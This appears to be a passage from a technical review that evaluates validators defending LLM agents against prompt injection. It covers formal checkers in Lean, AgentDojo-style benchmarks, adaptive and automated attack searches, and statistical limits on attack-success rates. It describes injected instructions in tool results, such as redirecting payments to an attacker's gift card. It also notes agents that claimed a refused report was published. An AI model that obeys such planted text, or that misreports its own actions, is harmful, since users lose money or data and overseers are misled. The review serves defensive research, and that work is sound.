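Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could deceive any model that read untrusted text. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, rather than measuring how often attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them, while lists of permitted tools ruled out between 82.7% and 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the tool lists ruled out 32.4%. In a smaller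 Toolathlon test with four models, Sapien ruled out between 62.5% and 85.0%. These figures describe a worst case, whereas FORGE was tested with an agent that resisted many attacks on its own, so the 5% to 7% of AgentDojo attacks that Sapien did not rule out do not show that Sapien is weaker than FORGE.

Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On Toolathlon, the completion rate with Gemini 3.8 Flash was within 4% of the unguarded agent's. The main drawback was the time needed to write a policy, which was 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, longer than many of the tasks themselves took.

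In more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, the agent was allowed to write a certain file or message, and the attack lay in the meaning of what it wrote. In 16% of the failures on Toolathlon and 2% on AgentDojo, the model wrote a looser policy than it could have written in the policy language. For example, one policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who would receive the money. The remaining failures, all on AgentDojo, used reading tools that the policy had left unrestricted so that the agent could explore. Other policies were too strict and blocked legitimate work, as when one required the name "London Luxury Hotel" but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

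Nobody reviews these policies before they take effect, whereas AID-Guard has the user sign the permissions. The policies are also vague when the request is vague. For example, if two people called Bob have written to the user, the policy for "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

### What a proof adds

Even if the rules are good, the program that applies them may contain a mistake, as Leong's check on the age of records did. Tests find such a mistake only if they include an input that triggers it, while a mathematical proof can cover every input. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, so people can write both programs and proofs in it, and it checks each step of a proof.

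Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, used Lean for both the rules and the checker of their validator. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. Let c stand for the proposed call together with the trusted facts and the history of earlier calls, and let P, R and F be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to c. LeanGuard computes

Allow(c) ⇔ (some p in P holds) ∧ (every r in R holds) ∧ (no f in F holds) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

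The last condition makes LeanGuard fail closed. Without it, a rule such as "the customer has not withdrawn consent" might count as satisfied just because the consent record was missing.

Rules can also refer to the past. A cancellation may require that the agent has already looked up the order, or that a condition has held since some event. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of such rules separately, in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They proved that the program's decision agrees with that definition for every policy and history. Lean checks the proof when the developers build the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

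### LeanGuard's six steps

In Sankar and colleagues' example, a customer wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. An attacker has planted a note in a tool result, stating that the customer has already approved the exchange and telling the agent to charge the difference to a specific gift card, which belongs to the attacker. The agent treats the note as true and proposes the exchange.

1. The software that runs the agent intercepts the call and treats everything in it as untrusted data.
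2. An adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's authoritative records and labels it with a digest of the state that matters for this decision.
3. The adapter derives the facts that the rules need, including who owns the order, which payment methods are on the account, and whether the customer has confirmed this exchange.
4. The checker decides. It refuses this call because there is no confirmation and the gift card is not on the account. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer.
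5. If the checker allows a call, LeanGuard records a reservation before the tool runs. A repeat of a single-use action then fails, even if the first attempt has not yet returned a result.
6. The tool runs, and LeanGuard records success, failure or an unknown outcome. An unknown outcome keeps the reservation, so a lost reply does not lead to a second exchange.

### An approval for one exact proposal

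The note in the example would fail however it was worded, because the rule requires a confirmation record rather than text that mentions approval. Only the software around the agent can create these records, and neither the agent nor a tool's output can write to them.

To obtain a confirmation, that software builds a proposal that names the action, its arguments, the order, the digest of the shop's records and the details the customer will see. The customer confirms on a trusted screen. The confirmation counts only if it matches the later call on all these points and nobody has used or revoked it. If the agent substitutes a different card or the order changes before the call, the customer has to confirm again.

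Agenra, a policy language with a checker written in Lean, restricts approvals even more tightly. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice. A reviewer may approve one particular summary. If the agent produces the summary again, the approval does not cover the new copy, even if every word is the same. Any attempt to send the summary uses up the approval, even if the attempt fails.

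LeanGuard's proof does not cover the step that turns a customer's words in a real conversation, such as "yes, go ahead", into a confirmation record. In the tests, a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its confirmations were wrong.

### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the written policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they carried out none, which follows from its design. The share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 70.9% when its refusals included a reason, and was 68.9% when they did not.

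Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. In 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, it found a correction and proved it acceptable. The correction was usually to send a refund to the original payment method. This search ran afterwards on recorded calls, so no agent has yet used its suggestions.

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Its "direct" attacks are in the instructions the agent receives, and its "indirect" attacks are in content the agent reads.

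| Measure | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The last row explains much of the first two. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. An agent that cannot book, pay or file will resist most attacks, but it will also fail most tasks. In the medical tasks, the policy blocked patient registration, and little else could work without it. Even with those tasks excluded, ordinary task completion fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

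On telecom tasks, which rarely require changing a record, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This is good evidence that LeanGuard works for read-only tasks, but it has not been tested on DTap with an agent that has realistic write permissions.

### Agenra and changes to a policy

Organisations keep revising their policies, and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove that widening a permission can break a legitimate task as well as allow a new action. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, so it can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, because Agenra applies the first one that fits. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

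Agenra can certify that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. On 51 revisions that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. It also certified a real change, in which an open-source application raised its free-message limit from five to ten.

Such a certificate does not show whether the revised policy is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending Alice's report from one to two preserves everything that worked before but also permits a second approved send.

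In trials with live agents, attacks led unguarded agents to send the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs with the Qwen model and 1 of 20 with the Hermes model. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simpler handwritten guard. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 deliveries and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In a further test with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard. The trials therefore give no reason to prefer Agenra to careful handwritten checks for a single task. Its advantage would be in maintaining many policies over time.

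### What is proved and what is assumed

| System | Proved in Lean | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | The checker allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the written rules and no check ends in an error | The adapter reports the records faithfully, and every consequential call passes through the checker |
| Agenra | A certified revision preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed; an argument covered by a rule about its origin came from the named tool | The surrounding Python code passes on calls correctly, tools have only their declared effects, source labels are right, and calls run one at a time |

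Both proofs also take the rules as given. Agenra's first policy for the report required the text sent to Alice to be public, but not to come from the report. Five recorded trial calls would have sent her other public text, and Agenra's checker accepted all five, as its rules required. The handwritten guard refused them. The researchers then added a rule that the text must come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields, and Agenra now refuses all five. An agent could still feed an attacker's text through that tool unless another rule restricts its input. LeanGuard's policies likewise cover only the part of the benchmark's instructions that software can check when a tool is called.

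The facts a checker relies on can also be wrong. Agenra takes Alice's address only from a designated directory. If somebody has tampered with the directory, the checker will apply its rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person. CXI's typed releases depend on the records behind them in the same way.

Finally, a proof about the checker covers only effects that reach it. FORGE does not detect network connections that the agent's code opens outside the tools and web libraries it monitors. LeanGuard refuses calls whose effects it cannot determine, such as general shell commands, but it does not examine the agent's replies. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed a record in any of the 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it. The harm was in what the agent told the customer, such as a wrong bill, an invented company policy or a request for card details under a pretext.

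## What attack tests of validators measure

A test that checked only customers' records would have given LeanGuard a perfect score, because the attacks that succeeded against it caused harm in the agent's replies. An attack success rate depends on what the test counts as harm and on which tasks and attacks it includes.

### How a test turns runs into rates

Many of the studies described so far used AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates several applications, including a bank, a team chat and a travel service, and gives the agent tools to work in them. Each test case starts with a user task, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The benchmark plants instructions to carry out an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account, where the agent will read them during the task. Afterwards, an outcome checker written in ordinary code inspects the simulated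 bank and records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

Pairing every user task with every attacker goal turns the banking suite's 16 tasks and 9 goals into 144 cases. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved the goal. The task success rate is the share of user tasks that the agent completed, and researchers often measure it both with and without planted text. They score the two outcomes separately because an agent can pay the right bill and also make the attacker's transfer.

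Code can check an amount or a recipient, but it can't easily tell whether an email contains a false promise. For such cases, *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses code to extract the relevant field and a language model to answer one yes-or-no question about it. People who checked a sample of runs agreed with 173 of the 178 automatic scores.

An attack success rate may be low because the model ignored the planted text or because a filter removed it before the model read it. The validator affects the result only if the model proposes the attacker's action. When that happens, the test has to record separately whether the validator blocked the call and whether the action took effect. Without these records, a validator can look more effective than it was in a test like PACT's, where the models resisted nearly every attack unaided.

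### An adapted attack on Progent

AgentDojo's standard attack uses the same handwritten wording for every goal, so a defence can do well against it by recognising that wording. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the text to the defence.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, recount a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences that try to recognise malicious text or train the model to ignore it. Most had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. None of the twelve was a validator that checks actions.

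Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent, which does check actions. In Progent, a language model writes rules for each task that set which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, and ordinary code enforces them. The model can also revise the rules after reading tool results, so text planted in those results might influence it. The researchers wrote an attack aimed at the rule-writing model. They used an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, and ran the test three times.

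| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, but that attack was probably weak, because it did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording aimed at Progent's model was less persuasive to the agent, so the agent attempted fewer harmful calls. The counts are also small. In the team chat, successes fell from 13 to 5 in 120 attempts, or from 10.8% to 4.2%. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent resisted every attack there without help.

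Both of Progent's mean rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points or less across the three runs. The runs used the same tasks and attacks, with the model's randomness turned down, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how a different attack would do. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that an attack using only permitted tools might still succeed. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

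Progent also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1% with the standard attack and 25.8% with the adapted one. It required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### AutoDojo's automated search

An adapted attack written by hand tests the attacker's ingenuity as much as the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. Its program has a language model write an attack and tries it on the defended agent. The program then gives the model only the number of successful cases, without identifying the defence, and the model writes another attack. This continues for six rounds in all.

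Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, team-chat and travel suites. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | AutoDojo's attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like injected instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
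| DRIFT | Filters text and checks calls against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Checks tools and arguments against rules for the task | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that came from untrusted content | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Checks where each argument came from against a written policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard and CaMeL performed equally well against the standard attack. When the attacks could adapt, more than a quarter succeeded against PIGuard and still none against CaMeL.

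In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't call tools, extracts details from untrusted text. CaMeL checks where an argument came from, and rewording an attack doesn't change that, so rewording helps the attacker little. Under AutoDojo, attacks on CaMeL succeeded 0.0% to 1.8% of the time across the five models. Agents using CaMeL completed 26.3% to 52.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.2% to 89.5% without a defence. ROPE also tracks origins and reduced task completion much less, though several of AutoDojo's developers also designed ROPE.

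AutoDojo's rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, for two reasons:

- Progent and DRIFT rely on a second language model to write or apply their policies. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search with a cheaper model in that role and then measured the finished attacks with GPT-4o in it. An attacker who searched against the configuration actually in use could do better.
- The search starts from existing attacks but has to return a newly written one, even if an existing attack worked better. A real attacker would simply use the better one. Against Progent with GPT-4o-mini, that means a success rate of at least 8.2%, not 7.7%.

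A longer search also raised attack success against PIGuard, from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. Ma and colleagues report no margins of error, so the half-point difference between Progent's two rates is not meaningful, but the rise from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard is far too large to be chance.

An average attack success rate also depends on how precisely users state their requests. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything, 31.1% when the agent had to take details such as an amount from a document, and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the document. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used are of this last type, so the average is a poor guide to how an assistant would fare if its users often say "do the tasks on my to-do list". Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at 11% or less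 for all three types of request, but on many of the open-ended tasks they allowed the agent only to read, which also prevents it from carrying out the tasks on the user's own list.

### Attacks that change a detail of the task

In most AgentDojo attacks, the planted text gives the agent an extra task, but Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that alter the task the agent already has. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The amount in the record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99. Unlike Leo's refund, this one is legitimate, and only the buyer's amount is wrong.

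Zhang and colleagues count such a claim as an attack only if the user's request settles the decision, or names a record or procedure that does, and the planted text contradicts the result. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer from the buyer would be misinformation rather than an attack, because the buyer is the right source for that question.

The benchmark has 90 cases set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Each case has several attacks that lead to the same harm through different false beliefs, for example about the rules, the available options or the current situation. The researchers ran all 1,433 attacks with five models, which gave 7,165 attacked runs for each defence.

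| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT's text filter alone | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT's filter and plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL allowed 90 successful attacks in 7,165 runs, compared with 1,221 without a defence. It completed 60 of 450 ordinary runs, compared with 429 for the undefended agents. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies for this benchmark themselves and decided which fields of each tool result to trust, so their policies may have caused some of the failures. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported much better results on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The number of tasks that agents fail to complete because of CaMeL evidently varies a great deal with the model,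 the tasks and the policy.

Progent barely reduced these attacks, because the harmful call uses a tool that the task requires and the wrong value arrives only while the agent is working. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of runs with two models, in which agents under Progent or the full version of DRIFT proposed 173 calls that contained the attacker's change. The policies blocked 11 of these calls, and 144 of the attacks took effect.

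DRIFT's protection came almost entirely from its filter, which removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. Adding the plan did not lower the attack success rate, and it lowered task completion by nine points. The filter was best at catching text that specified an outcome for the agent to pursue. These attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for attacks that made a false claim about the current state of affairs. False claims are harder to filter because they look like the information the agent needs for its task.

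Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source entitled to set it. Santos-Grueiro's field rule works this way, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

### Two designs moved to the shell

Progent and CaMeL were built for structured tool calls. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of validator on shell commands. In its benchmark, an agent works on 40 software tasks in an isolated environment, issuing one shell command at a time. Files and program output contain 56 planted attacks, such as leaking a login key or weakening a file's permissions. Without a defence, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded across 19 models.

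Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent by identifying the programs each command would start and the places it would send data, then comparing these with an allowlist derived from the user's task. From CaMeL, they kept the central principle that the policy is based only on the user's request and later text cannot change it, and they used this to check where a command's data would go. Rebuilding all of CaMeL was beyond the scope of the study.

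Each version was tested with five models on 200 cases per model. In nine of the ten comparisons, the margin of error for the attack success rate overlapped with that of the undefended agent. In the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the Progent version, the rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. A spending cap had cut that model's runs short in the main test, so its low starting rate may not reflect resistance to attacks.

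The researchers limit this finding to their own shell-level adaptations, not Progent or CaMeL in general. They are right to, because Li's ShellPlan, a validator designed for shell commands, did much better. The comparison could also have missed a small benefit. With GPT-4o-mini, both adaptations lowered attack success from 46.5% to 43.0%, and 200 cases are too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

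The effect on task success was easier to see. With the Progent version, the success rate fell from 54.0% to 17.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 71.5% to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the model it was based on. But Narisetty and colleagues report that in Nasr's study, adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time.

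### Low rates from doing less

A validator that refused every call would have an attack success rate of zero. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation with a similar result on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, where CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each application. In that evaluation, no attack succeeded against CaMeL with any model, and no agent completed a user task.

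Less extreme cases require some arithmetic. Let A₀ be the attack success rate without a validator, and let U₀ and U₁ be the shares of user tasks completed under attack without and with it. A validator that knew nothing about attacks and simply stopped some runs at random would reduce both rates in the same proportion. Its attack success rate would be about

A₀ × U₁ / U₀.

A validator that does better than this is stopping attacks more often than ordinary work. The table applies the formula to the published rates.

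| Test | Expected from random stopping | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, standard attack (Narisetty and colleagues) | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attack (Ma and colleagues) | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| Progent, altered tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| CaMeL, altered tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The comparison is rough because blocking an attack sometimes helps the agent finish its real task, but it helps distinguish results that look alike. CaMeL's attack rates are very low in both tests. Random stopping would still have let nearly a third of attacks succeed on AgentDojo, but it would have achieved most of CaMeL's reduction on the altered tasks. Progent clearly distinguished attacks from ordinary work when the attacker added a task, but did no better than random stopping when the attacker changed a detail.

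### Checkers that miss the harm

An outcome checker can make mistakes in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues scored each run with a language model and, separately, with code that looked for traces such as a modified file. The two scores disagreed in 10.8% of runs. Usually the model flagged an agent that had adopted the attacker's goal without leaving the trace the code checked for. In other cases the code found a trace that the agent would probably have left anyway during its normal work.

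The researchers also asked people to label 219 runs. Among the runs that could be compared, the single model they used for scoring missed 24 of the 60 that people judged compromised. The researchers deliberately included many disputed runs in the sample, so the model's usual error rate is probably lower. A majority vote of three models matched the human labels much more closely.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) planted a unique secret in each run, then examined the files and delivered messages instead of relying on the validators' own logs. Their original checker still missed the secret in three messages. Two of these came from runs protected only by a guard that inspected proposed calls, and counting them raised that guard's failures from two to four in six attacks.

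The main experiment shows how two controls can fail when combined, even if each works on its own. A coding agent has to upload a status report. A sandbox blocks the agent's network access, so a program outside the sandbox sends the agent's requests after a guard approves them. The guard checks the destination of each request but not its contents.

| Controls | Attacks that caused harm, of 36 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 24 |
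|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and outside sender | 4 | 24 |

The sandbox stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate upload. The outside sender restored both the uploads and the leaks, because the guard accepted a secret addressed to the approved service. Testing the sandbox alone would have misrepresented the combined system. Adding a simple check of request contents reduced the harmful runs from four to two.

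In a smaller follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a few exact messages. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because they separated two lines in an unexpected way. When the validator converted messages to a standard form before comparing them, both reports got through and both attacks still failed. Four runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show how canonicalisation can prevent a false refusal. After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent told the user that it had published the report, so a test that relied on the agent's account would have recorded four deliveries.

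Missing results can also make harm counts misleading. In a further 80 runs with commercially named components, 12 had no score because the guard's language model returned no usable answer. For the combination with an outside sender, two of the seven scored attacks caused harm. If all five unscored attacks had also caused harm, the count would have been seven of twelve. In the same experiment, an attack on a protected file never worked even without a defence, so its failure under the various controls was not evidence that they protected the file.

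### What a zero rules out

Even with a perfect checker, a test in which no attack succeeds doesn't establish a success rate of zero. Suppose each attack has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

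If none of 400 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.75%. A true rate of 1% would produce no successes in 400 attempts less than 2% of the time, while a rate of 0.5% would do so about 13% of the time. The result therefore makes a 1% rate implausible but doesn't rule out 0.5%.

The upper bound on the attack success rate applies only to attacks like those in the sample. PIGuard blocked all 389 of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which gives an upper bound of 0.77% for attacks with the standard wording. But 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against the same defence on the same tasks. The same restriction applies to other results of zero, such as CXI's 400 episodes without an escape and Closure's result with its generated wallet objects.

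The trials also have to be independent, and benchmark cases rarely are. Suppose 400 runs use only 20 attack texts, each tried on 20 tasks, and each text either always works or never does. The test then amounts to 20 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.75% to about 14%. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the 90 cases instead of the 7,165 runs, which gave a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.1% for CaMeL's attack success rate. Treating every run as independent would have given about 1.0% to 1.5%, which is much too narrow.

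Real attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 0.75% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0075)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 53%.

Attempts on the same target are not independent in practice, so the actual success rate over repeated attempts can be lower than a calculation assuming independence gives. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against adaptive attacks in coding environments. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 99% by the hundredth.

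The inputs tried by an attacker who learns from failures are even less like a random sample. AutoDojo's search discards wordings that fail and develops those that work, so it concentrates on whatever weakness the defence has, however few of all possible attacks would exploit it. Suppose a validator wrongly accepts one input in a million. A random test of 400 inputs would almost certainly miss the mistake, but someone who reads the validator's code might find it in an afternoon. If the validator applies fixed rules, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a refused call, but a wrongly accepted input will keep working until somebody fixes the rule.
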